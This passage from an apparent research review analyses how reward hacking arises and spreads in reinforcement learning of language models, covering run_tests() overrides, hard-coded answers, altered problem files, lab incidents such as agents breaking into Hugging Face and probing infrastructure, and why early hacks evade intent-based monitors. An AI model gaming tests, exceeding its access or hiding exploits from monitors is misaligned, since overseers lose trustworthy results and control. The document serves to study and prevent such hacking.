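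Higher entropy early in a run helps the model find exploits for the same reason it helps with finding solutions. If it doubles the rate of the 0.09% exploit, the average wait for the first one falls from 4.3 steps to 2.2, and growth under the centred law is initially four times as fast. It may also double the rate of rare genuine solutions, in which case the net effect on the hack rate depends on whether the model can find any genuine solutions to the problem.

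Sampling temperature changes the same quantity more directly. In a two-way choice, sampling at temperature T raises a token's odds to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.7 reduces an exploit's probability from 0.09% to 0.0045% and lengthens the average wait to 88 steps. Deng and colleagues used this temperature and also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. That cut-off would remove an exploit that depends on a single 0.09% token, but not one built from three tokens of 9.7% each. Their models still learned to hack, so the hacks that spread must have consisted of tokens that survived the cut-off.

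Once one behaviour dominates, low entropy keeps it dominant. If 99% of rollouts exploit the verifier and the rest are honest attempts that fail, about 85% of groups of sixteen contain only exploits and provide no training signal. The other groups make the honest attempts less likely. A genuine solution earns the same reward as the exploits, so training doesn't favour it over them.

A KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model in groups where every rollout passes, unless the system discards those groups. Golechha and colleagues skip the update for groups without a training signal, so at a hack rate of 99% the penalty would act on only about 15% of groups.

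Entropy collapse also preserves honest behaviour. If the model settles on genuine solutions before it has found the exploit, and the exploit's probability falls from 0.09% to 0.001%, the average wait for the exploit to appear grows from 4.3 steps to 390. Low entropy late in a run is therefore neither a sign of hacking nor a safeguard against it. The timing of the collapse matters more, because whichever behaviour is common at that point tends to stay.

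### Changing several settings at once

Golechha and colleagues also tried to produce hacking without prompt hints that described the exploits. They first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that discussed the three exploits. Before reinforcement learning, these models hacked very rarely without hints, whereas the original models never did. This is close to the case of a rare exploit, and the team had to encourage exploration before hacking would take hold. They raised the upper clip bound and the group size above their values in the runs with hints, and set β to 0.

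With these settings, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. This is consistent with the claim that exploration helps rare exploits spread. But the team changed the clip bound and the group size together and reports no comparison that changes only one, so we can't tell which setting mattered.

The failure of the GPT-OSS models suggests that exploration settings matter less than the starting rate. When the team accidentally combined the documents with prompts that described the exploits, all four models learned to hack.

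*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also changes several settings at once. Its runs with hints in the prompt used groups of 16 and no KL penalty, while its runs after document training used groups of 32 and a KL penalty with β = 0.01. Any difference in hacking between them could come from the hints, the documents, the group size or the penalty.

UK AISI's June runs isolate the effect of the KL coefficient β by comparing values of 0 and 0.02. Deng and colleagues also used β values of 0.001 and 0.01 among their 325 runs, but they don't report its effect separately. They did find that the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate both changed when hacking began. No published experiment appears to vary only the clip bound or only the entropy on a hackable task.

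## How hack rates rise in open experiments and in laboratories

Researchers define the onset of hacking differently. Deng and colleagues use the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, use the first checkpoint at which the hack rate is at least 25% on two evaluations in a row.

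An exploit that takes over completely crosses the 25% and 50% thresholds close together in time. Under the growth law for exact normalization, an exploit that starts at 0.1% needs about 61 units of time to reach 25% and only 2.3 more to reach 50%. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, the hack rate reached 25% near step 164 and about 40% near step 180. The choice of threshold matters more when hacking levels off, because a run that settles at 40% has an onset under the 25% rule and none under the 50% rule. Deng and colleagues set the onset of such a run to its last step, so their averages don't distinguish a late takeover from no takeover.

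What a study labels a hack can matter more than the threshold. Deng and colleagues include correct programs that contain a harmful run_tests(). Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it scores at least 80% on the weak tests and under 10% on the full suite. This excludes those correct programs and any program that solves a fair part of the problem. The hack rate in Li and colleagues' run, described earlier, barely crosses 50% by a strict count but could cross it much earlier by a broader one.

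### Takeover in the run_tests() environment

Wong, Engels and Nanda's baseline runs come closest to the case where a rare exploit takes over. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its rollouts, the starting rate used in several calculations above. The team trained it with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with 256 rollouts per step.

The model found the loophole and was hacking regularly within about 80 to 100 steps. By then it had written 20,000 to 26,000 programs. At the starting rate, only about 18 to 23 of them would have contained a hack or an attempted hack.

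After 200 training steps, the team tested the models on separate problems. About 79% of the answers were hacks, and another 14% were correct programs that also defined a test function. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so the hacking came from the rewards for exploiting the loophole, not from training on code in general.

In some runs, correct programs with their own tests became less common towards the end, while outright hacks became more common. This can happen because once a replacement run_tests() guarantees a pass, the correctness of the rest of the code no longer affects the reward, so training does nothing to preserve a correct algorithm.

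The model may have produced some of the original hacks because it misunderstood who was supposed to write run_tests(), but misunderstanding may not account for all of them. The team tried one prompt that explained how the function should behave and another that made clear that defining it would override the evaluation. Both still led to hacking within 200 steps, although the rate was only about 21% with the more detailed explanation. The team trained only once with each prompt.

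*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which mainly tests countermeasures, used ten random seeds and 400 steps, or about 6.5 passes through the problems. One pass therefore takes about 62 steps, so hacking took over in the earlier runs during the second pass, when the model was training on problems it had already attempted. In a second environment, based on biographies, hacking began much earlier, and 200 steps were enough.

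### Hacking that falls before it rises

Hack rates don't always start near zero. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on LeetCode problems with GRPO and the same reward scheme. Both models could overwrite run_tests(), and a large fraction of the rollouts did so from the first step, although no prompt encouraged it.

Most of these early attempts failed because the models wrote real test cases into the function, and their own programs then failed those tests. Over the first ten steps or so, the models moved away from rewriting the tests, and until about step 25 they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the test cases with print statements that could not fail. Successful hacks dominated the rest of training. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for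 both models.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what a passing output looks like. The group comparison could explain the pattern more simply. A rewrite that fails its own tests gets no more reward than an honest failure, so whenever an honest solution passes in the same group, the update moves the model away from rewriting. A rewrite that always passes gets a positive advantage in any group that contains a failure. If the print-statement version was rare at first, it could grow while the common version declined, and a count of all attempts would fall and then rise. Wu and Tang don't report how common the print-statement version was at the start, so this explanation remains untested.

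Their experiments do show that honest success delays the return of hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never went back to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. The researchers also limited how many correct rollouts per step could contribute to the update, and lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase in both models. This is better evidence than the comparison of easy and hard problems because it changes how much honest work training reinforces without changing the problems.

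### What 325 runs show about onset

Most open experiments have a handful of runs per setting. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs under 33 recipes, each a combination of a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate and group size. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

In 305 of the runs, the loophole was the replaceable run_tests(). In the other 20, it was a weak check that ran only the examples shown in the prompt, which asked for minimal code that passed them. A rollout counted as a hack if it passed every example and none of the remaining tests. Among early programs that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong algorithms were relatively common and clear hard-coding of the answers was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A plausible reason is that hard-coded answers always pass the examples, while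 a wrong algorithm passes only when the examples miss its mistake.

The starting hack rate did not determine onset, and a model with a higher starting rate can take longer to reach it. In Prime Intellect's keyword experiment, by contrast, rarer words generally took longer. But that experiment held the model and prompt fixed and varied only the word, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different starting policies, which can also differ in how many problems they solve and how quickly they learn.

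The wide label may also contribute, because it counts a harmful run_tests() even when it fails to earn a pass, and training doesn't reinforce failed attempts. A model could therefore start with a high labelled hack rate but few rewarded hacks, as Wu and Tang's models apparently did. The growth laws concern the frequency of rewarded exploits, so a high labelled rate followed by a long wait doesn't contradict them. Deng and colleagues don't separate the two explanations.

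Changing the training recipe changed when hacking began, even when the starting model stayed the same. Hacking could begin earlier with larger groups or when training started with the easiest problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few genuine solutions compete with an exploit the model has already discovered. This fits the arithmetic of the group comparison, in which an exploit's advantage shrinks as more genuine solutions in the same group pass.

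Prime Intellect found that difficulty had a similar effect on the spread of a single hidden keyword, "silver". The word reached half of the responses in 38 steps when the main task was almost impossible, but took 77 steps when the task was moderately difficult and the model could gradually improve at it. It took 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model already had full marks. This last result does not carry over to the run_tests() environment, because the keyword added reward on top of a perfect score, whereas replacing the tests adds no reward for a program that already passes.

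The order of problems can also delay hacking. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand and used their simulator to choose four. In real training, these four delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders, including random and easy-first. They didn't prevent it. Before onset, the share of correct programs without hacks was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay didn't come from a general failure to learn.

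### Predicting the onset

SimHack, the simulator, replaces the language model with the per-problem probabilities described earlier, which Deng and colleagues estimate from rollouts made before training. At each simulated step, it picks problems in the recipe's order, draws a group of outcomes for each one and updates the probabilities.

The update works on log-odds. Let Δ be the amount by which training has so far shifted the log-odds of a correct answer or a hack on one problem, relative to other outcomes. Leaving out a smoothing term, the simulator applies

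Δ ← Δ + ρ(a · Δ + b)

where ρ follows the learning-rate schedule. The number a controls how strongly the step amplifies or weakens earlier shifts, and b adds a new one. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn, weighted by GRPO's normalized advantages, and outcomes on one problem can change the odds on every other. Deng and colleagues fit these dependencies to real runs by choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most likely. Because the simulator has the division by the standard deviation built in, its accuracy is not separate evidence that this division speeds up hacking.

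In the main test, the simulator learned from ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the larger model's median onset. The table below breaks down by recipe the average errors given earlier. It covers SimHack and the comparison that uses five real runs to predict five others.

| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack's error | Error from five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
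| Random order, first seed | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second seed | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |

SimHack's average error is 11.3%, less than half the 23.5% from five real runs. This is partly because the simulator produces 100 trajectories per recipe, which makes its median much less noisy than a median of five. The right-hand column also shows how much results can vary between runs of the same recipe. When the most-hacked problems came last, one set of five runs predicted another set poorly.

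The zero errors in the first row probably occur because hacking never reached 50% at the lower learning rate, in which case every onset, real or simulated, would equal the last step. Correctly predicting that hacking will not take over during the run is useful, but it is different from predicting when it will. Excluding the recipe with the lower learning rate, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs.

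The ten small reference runs together take about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49. Simulation therefore uses less compute than training the larger model when a developer wants to compare three or more recipes, not counting the initial rollouts. But the reference runs must use the same pool of problems and contain the same loophole, and someone must already be able to recognize the hack, so SimHack can forecast the spread of known exploits only.

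Results from a single planted loophole may also make hacking look more inevitable than it is. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Across many variations of reinforcement learning, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily generalize hacking from one problem to another. The design may also have slowed learning, since each exploit had fewer than 30 problems on average, whereas every problem in the run_tests() environment rewards the same trick.

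### Signs that appear before the hack rate rises

Beigi and colleagues looked for a signal that could warn developers while hacks are still too rare to show up in a plot. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with GRPO on CodeContests problems, using weak tests with the same three loopholes as the UK AI Security Institute's environment. The model's score on the full tests peaked near step 100 and then collapsed, while its score on the weak tests kept rising. The hack rate levelled off near 65%.

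At regular points in training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of programs that hacked the weak tests. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and how it exploited them. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of hacks for which all three answers received at least 4. The researchers call the underlying ability Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation, or PRIME.

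The model's judgement of correctness passed the researchers' threshold near step 27, its predictions of what the tests would accept near step 47, and its explanations of the exploits near step 103. The combined score for these three abilities passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate began to rise.

The exact lead depends on two thresholds that have no natural relation to each other, and the researchers describe 0.35 as a descriptive choice, but they report the same order with nearby values. Grouping checkpoints by hack rate gives better evidence. Checkpoints with hack rates below 5% but high probe scores averaged a 37% hack rate twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that had hack rates of 15% to 30% but low probe scores. The probe thus added information beyond the current hack rate, at least for a model with three known loopholes.

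Beigi and colleagues also switched the reward to the full tests at about step 180. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the probe score barely changed. When they restored the weak tests 80 steps later, the hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time. They see the faster return as consistent with a retained ability to exploit the tests. A higher starting rate could produce a similar speed-up even if no such ability remained. Under exact normalization, the two-behaviour model takes seven times as long to reach 25% from 0.1% as from 3%, close to the observed factor of 7.5. This comparison is only suggestive, because the original starting rate isn't known and the tests gave partial credit.

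EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of an exploit directly while it was still low. The obvious method, sampling and counting, needs thousands of rollouts to find a behaviour that occurs once in several thousand attempts. EleutherAI instead used importance sampling. It started the model's reasoning with a few words that made an exploit more likely, recorded how often an exploit followed, and then multiplied each success by

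(probability that the model would write those words itself) / (probability that the sampling method would choose them)

This correction is right on average if the openings cover every way the model might arrive at an exploit. To get natural-sounding openings, EleutherAI trained a copy of the model on exploits with no reasoning attached, had the copy generate its own reasoning, and used the first few words as openings.

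Importance sampling gave estimates that were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, it put the exploit rate at 0.0000003%, while direct sampling gave 0.029%. At the directly sampled rate, a run of 25,600 rollouts would contain about seven exploits, but a developer who relied on the importance-sampling estimate would expect almost certainly none and wrongly conclude that the run was safe.

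The borrowed openings failed because most early exploits came after ordinary reasoning that never mentioned exploiting anything. When the model exploited in about 0.45% of attempts, 62.5% of the exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning. When the exploit rate reached 6.6%, that share had fallen to 16.7%. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar shift when their model considered a fixed set of hacks. It defended 82% of them as correct solutions at step 40, but only 14% at step 200. Both results suggest that a model's first hacks may look like mistakes, and that monitors that search for stated intentions will tend to miss them.

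The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated cases where the exploit rate later exceeded 10% from cases where it didn't. But there were only sixteen cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI considers the test too easy. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, which involves no groups or advantages, so the method still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

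### What laboratories have disclosed

Laboratories have described reward hacking in their own training runs, but mostly without rates. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts. In February 2026, the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one, and had gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the environments that had led to them.

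By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The defects included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as opportunities for hacking, so this figure measures neither the hack rate nor the share of hackable environments. Anthropic acknowledges that some flawed environments escaped detection and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the count may be incomplete.

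Anthropic later trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments. Models had hacked some of them in earlier training runs, and quality checks had found that the others were hackable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and would take potentially harmful actions in simulations to get them. The experiment shows that hackable production environments can have serious effects when a developer concentrates them in one run. It is weaker evidence about ordinary runs, where such environments are mixed with sound ones. Anthropic's announcement describes the model's behaviour after training but not how its hack rate rose.

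A later assessment of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems reports that Anthropic searched its reinforcement-learning transcripts for biased reasoning. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. Anthropic found examples, but they did not become more common over training, presumably because the habit doesn't bring enough extra reward.

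In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reviewed the reasoning that its models had written in earlier training and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the break-in. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and OpenAI notes that cheating can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate shortcut. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a positive reward.

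OpenAI's report also plots how often models probed infrastructure outside their task, which increased over part of one training run. Laboratories rarely publish measurements of how a related behaviour changes during their own training. But probing is not the same as a successful exploit, and a review of written reasoning can also show a rise if models become more explicit about what they are doing.

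Developers of open-weight models report similar problems. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba, states that many new forms of hacking emerged in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Agents found new ways to retrieve the real fix for a software bug from the project's online history. The team then blocked the commands involved and found by manual inspection that the hacking had effectively stopped. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents that obtained reference solutions in much the same way, and its developers also restricted access.

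When a hack appears late in training, its timing doesn't reveal whether training created a new ability or slowly amplified an old behaviour, because the growth laws show that an exploit can spend most of a run at rates too low to notice. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model becomes more capable. If so, the hack rate in a long production run would rise with each new exploit and fall whenever the developer fixed the check.

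*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a plot from the Qwen3-Coder-Next report that shows scores on a software-engineering benchmark over the course of training, with and without the block on hacking. The gap between the curves indirectly indicates how much hacking contributes to the score, but it isn't a count of hacks. The survey also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the reasoning model o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions during training. This trend in the model's preferences may not match the trend in its hack rate.

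Very few hack-rate curves from production training are public, and the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI omit figures needed for comparison with the open experiments, such as the starting rate, the group size and the advantage estimator. Researchers who plant a loophole can check every rollout for it, but a laboratory can count only the exploits that its monitors detect. Its measured hack rate can therefore rise because the monitors improved, or stay flat because the model found an exploit that they miss.

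## When a rare exploit fails to spread

A rare exploit can stay rare for a whole training run if genuine solutions are also available, or if the exploit doesn't always earn clearly more reward than the alternative. The two-behaviour model, in which any exploit with a positive starting probability eventually takes over, leaves out both cases. Several experiments designed to produce hacking produced little or none.

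### Competition from genuine solutions

Suppose a model can solve a problem, exploit the verifier or fail. Each genuine solution in a group lowers the exploit's advantage. Genuine solutions also receive the same advantage as the exploit, so if they are more numerous, the update reinforces them more. The exploit then becomes less likely because the probabilities must add up to one, not because the update penalises it directly.

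Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out a case in which each of the three behaviours has its own logit. With centred advantages and large groups, the logit of a passing behaviour rises in proportion to how common that behaviour already is. If g is the probability of a genuine solution and h that of an exploit, then

d ln(h/g)/dt = (1 − g − h)(h − g)

The exploit therefore gains on the genuine solution only if it is already the more common of the two.

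If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and exploits it 0.1% of the time, the exploit's probability rises at first because both passing behaviours gain at the expense of failures. Let g be the probability of a genuine solution and h the probability of the exploit. While h is much smaller than g, g grows at the rate 2g²(1 − g)² and h changes at the rate hg(1 − g)(1 − 2g). Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that h stays proportional to √(g(1 − g)), which peaks when g is one half. The exploit therefore rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%, then falls to about 0.03% by the time the model solves the problem 99% of the time. Exact division by the standard deviation changes both rates by the same factor, so h follows the same path relative to g.

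On problems the model can solve, an early rise in the hack rate is therefore weak evidence that the exploit will take over. But the exploit never quite disappears, so it can still spread if training later moves to problems the model can't solve, as may happen in the easy-first order that Deng and colleagues tested.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO to natural selection and extends the result to any number of behaviours. Among behaviours that earn the same reward, the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. Suppose ten different algorithms each make up 1% of the answers, and one exploit, always written the same way, makes up 2%. Genuine solutions outnumber the exploit five to one, but in this model the exploit eventually displaces them because it is more common than any single algorithm. Real algorithms share code and reasoning,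 so reinforcing one also helps the others. The exploit in this example would therefore need a share somewhere between 1% and 10% to gain ground.

The main result of *Rate or Fate?* is that verifier errors slow learning without changing its outcome, provided that the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The proof assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, so it doesn't cover exploits, which pass every time.

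### Hack bias and leakage

A real model doesn't have a separate logit for each behaviour. The same parameters produce genuine solutions, exploits and failures, so reinforcing one can strengthen another. Moya and colleagues derive a condition that allows for this. They define the hacked share, q, as the fraction of accepted answers that are exploits, and prove that it grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

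Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities that the model's answer is a genuine solution, a hack or a rejected answer, respectively. A step along s_H makes hacks as a whole more likely.

The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so the update favours them more as they become more common.

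The first term is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that make the model succeed honestly instead of failing also favour hacks over honest solutions, and negative if they favour honest solutions. With three separate logits, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, which gives the earlier result that hacks gain only when their share exceeds one half.

A simulation by Moya and colleagues shows how much the leakage matters. Its policy has four shared parameters and chooses among genuine, hacked and rejected answers to eight prompts. The features of the answers are abstract, but one of them could stand for brevity. Hacks are short and score +1 on this feature, while genuine solutions are longer and score −1. If failures are even longer than genuine solutions, learning to succeed means writing less, which helps hacks even more. If failures are too short, learning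 to succeed means writing more, which works against hacks.

At the start of training in the three cases below, the verifier accepts two-thirds of the answers, and 30% of the accepted answers are hacks. The fourth column shows the result of applying the condition above at that point.

| Brevity of failures | Leakage | Hack bias | Hacks gain if their share exceeds | Genuine solutions as reward rose |
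|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (longest) | +1 | 1.2 | 0% | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | 25% | Rose, then fell |
| +0.5 (shortest) | −3 | 1.2 | 75% | Rose throughout |

The rows have the same verifier, initial reward and initial number of hacks, and differ only in the nature of the failures. In the middle case, Moya and colleagues also varied the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. Genuine solutions kept increasing when that share was 10%, but declined throughout when it was 50%.

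For a rare exploit on a solvable problem, q and the hack bias are both close to zero, so whether the hacked share grows depends on the leakage. A likely source of positive leakage in the LeetCode environment is that every hack defines its own run_tests(), and some correct programs do too. If correct programs define it more often than failed ones, a model that learns to write correct programs also learns to define the function.

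If the model never solves a problem, every accepted answer is a hack and there is no competition, so the two-behaviour model applies.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending, which the model could copy. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% failures. After twenty rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the hack started out about as common as correct answers, the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to a rare one.

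The condition applies only to the current policy, because the hacked share and the gradients both change during training. The number of genuine solutions can still increase as the hacked share grows, if total acceptance rises fast enough.

### Weakening the honest alternative

If genuine solutions keep an exploit from spreading, limiting their influence should let it spread. Wu and Tang saw this when they capped how many correct rollouts could contribute to each step, and hacking returned sooner under tighter caps. The caps ranged from about 20% of the 256 rollouts per step down to 4%. Even Phi-4-mini went back to hacking on easy and medium problems under a cap.

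Once the models learned the exploit, they solved few problems honestly. After training on medium and hard problems, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it could overwrite the tests. When it couldn't, it solved 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole. For Llama 3.2 3B, the hack rate was 78.9%, and the solve rate was 1.9%, compared with 6.8% for the copy trained without the loophole.

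Competition took a different form in Prime Intellect's experiments, where a response could earn both the bonus for "silver" and the visible reward for following writing instructions. The word spread fastest when the visible task was almost impossible (38 steps), more slowly when it was very easy (47 steps), and slowest when the model could gradually improve at it (77 steps). In two other settings that fit this pattern, the word took 51 steps to spread when meeting any one instruction earned full marks, and 58 when the model could gradually improve at meeting all of them.

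Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two rewards compete for the small amount of information each update carries. The plain policy gradient has no such limit. Because the total reward is a weighted sum, the expected push towards "silver" at any given policy is the same whether or not the visible reward varies. But dividing by the group's standard deviation, if the runs did so, would shrink that push when the visible reward varied a lot. The rescaling in an Adam-type optimizer would do the same. Learning the visible task also changes the text that the word has to fit into.

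The difference between 38 and 77 steps is probably real, but the differences among 47, 51 and 58 are too small to interpret from single runs.

Tightening the task can backfire for the same reason. Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which excluded "silver". This made the visible reward harder to improve, and the model adopted "silver" more readily than before. Forbidding a known exploit therefore helps only if the penalty for using it outweighs the reward it brings.

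System prompts had less consistent effects. A 1-billion-parameter model took 64 steps to adopt the word without a system prompt, 51 when the prompt allowed it to optimize for any scoring pattern, and 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals. A 3-billion-parameter model took 66 steps without a system prompt and 53 with the ban on metals, but with the permissive prompt it had not adopted the word by step 100. Prime Intellect suggests that naming metals made "silver" more likely from the start. Nobody has explained why the larger model did not adopt the word in that time with the permissive prompt.

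### Four explanations for a negative result

When a run produces no hacking, its final hack rate can't show why. The training log often can, if someone has labelled the rollouts.

| Explanation | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| The model never samples the exploit | No exploits in any group |
| The reward gap is too small | Exploits that earn little more than honest attempts |
| Genuine solutions outcompete the exploit | Exploits with clearly positive advantages, but faster growth in genuine solutions |
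| The model learns the exploit and then loses it | A hack rate that rises and later falls |

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A longer run or a larger group can produce an exploit that the model has not yet sampled. Harder problems can allow an exploit to spread if genuine solutions had kept it rare.

### Countdown-Code and the missing first exploit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment built around an arithmetic game. The model must combine the given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by making the test always pass or by changing the problem. In one example, a model couldn't make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

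The team used GRPO to train eight off-the-shelf models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the game. The two that hacked began cheating as their honest performance levelled off, which fits the competition account.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models rarely cheated at the start of GRPO. Khalifa and colleagues write that all the models learned to exploit the test within 100 steps, but their detailed results are less uniform. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak hack rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

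A control run shows that the cheating examples caused the change in Qwen2.5-7B. When the team removed them from the data and repeated the same fine-tuning and GRPO, hacking stayed near zero and the model ended up solving about 78% of the problems honestly. The original Qwen2.5-7B therefore probably sampled this exploit too rarely for training to amplify it. If fine-tuning raised the exploit's rate to the 1.2% in the data, a step of 256 rollouts would contain about three exploits.

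The timing of those exploits may matter as much as their number. The researchers noticed that o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution. A model that imitates this habit cheats mostly on problems that are too hard for it. Few genuine solutions pass on those problems, so the exploit's advantage is close to the maximum.

The outcome for Llama 3.2 3B was very sensitive to the mix of examples. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating. Llama 3.2 3B then reached a hack rate of about 80% at all three proportions. The 5% set contained only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original data, but produced far more hacking. The researchers conclude that, for models this small, the proportion of cheating examples matters more than their number. Another possible reason is that the smaller sets also contained far fewer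 honest solutions, so the model's honest attempts may have competed less well with its cheating ones.

Results from Qwen2.5-3B support the same conclusion. Its hack rate ended at about 60% after GRPO alone, but levelled off at about 19% when the model was first fine-tuned on the set with 5% cheating. The 1,900 honest solutions in that set probably reduced hacking more than the 100 cheating ones increased it.

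We don't know why Llama 3.1 8B didn't take up the exploit. It was given the same cheating examples as the models that did, but without counts of early exploits, we can't tell whether it rarely sampled the exploit or sampled it at first and then stopped. The same uncertainty applies to the GPT-OSS models in the UK AI Security Institute's runs that didn't hack after being given documents about exploits.

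### Seven failed attempts in Wordle

The blog post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an attempt to produce hacking in Wordle, a word-guessing game. A green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that is in the word but in the wrong place. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first learned to play from 24,000 examples written by a scripted teacher. GRPO training then used a reward for collecting coloured tiles rather than for solving the game quickly. The intended exploit was to prolong games to collect more tiles.

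The first four runs averaged the tile reward over the turns of a game, and the post estimates that the exploit earned only 0.03 to 0.04 points more than playing well. If luck alone gave the rewards in a group a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.04 would raise a game's advantage by 0.2 on average. By comparison, with pass/fail rewards, a lone exploit in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.5. GRPO instead made the model better at Wordle, raising its solve rate from 57.5% to 66.5% in one run and to 68.0% in another.

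The experiment's checks on its rewards kept the gap small. The researcher used a reward only if a competent player scored higher on it than a random one and it correlated with fast solving. A reward for yellow tiles alone failed both checks, so no run used it. Excluding it made the test more realistic, since a developer would probably reject such a reward too, but it also removed the easiest exploit.

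The last three runs added up the tile rewards instead of averaging them, so longer games could earn more. In the sixth run, yellow tiles also counted for more than green ones. A player who prolonged games could now earn about 3.3 points, compared with about 2 for a fast solver. The model had already sampled the rewarded behaviour before GRPO, when its six-turn games averaged about 2.0 points and its two-turn games about 1.1. Neither a missing exploit nor a small reward gap therefore explains why the behaviour didn't spread.

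The post describes the sixth run as learning the exploit and then losing it. The average game lasted 5.38 and then 6.00 turns between about the 60th and 80th groups, but only 3.75 by the 100th. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each average probably describes a single group of eight games (the averages match totals of 43, 48 and 30 turns). All eight games in a group use the same secret word, so a hard word makes every game longer. The Olmo run in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments that learned to hack and then stopped is a better example.

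Removing the KL penalty in the seventh run made no clear difference. The solve rate started and ended at 60.5%, and the score that rewards faster solutions fell from 0.297 to 0.278.

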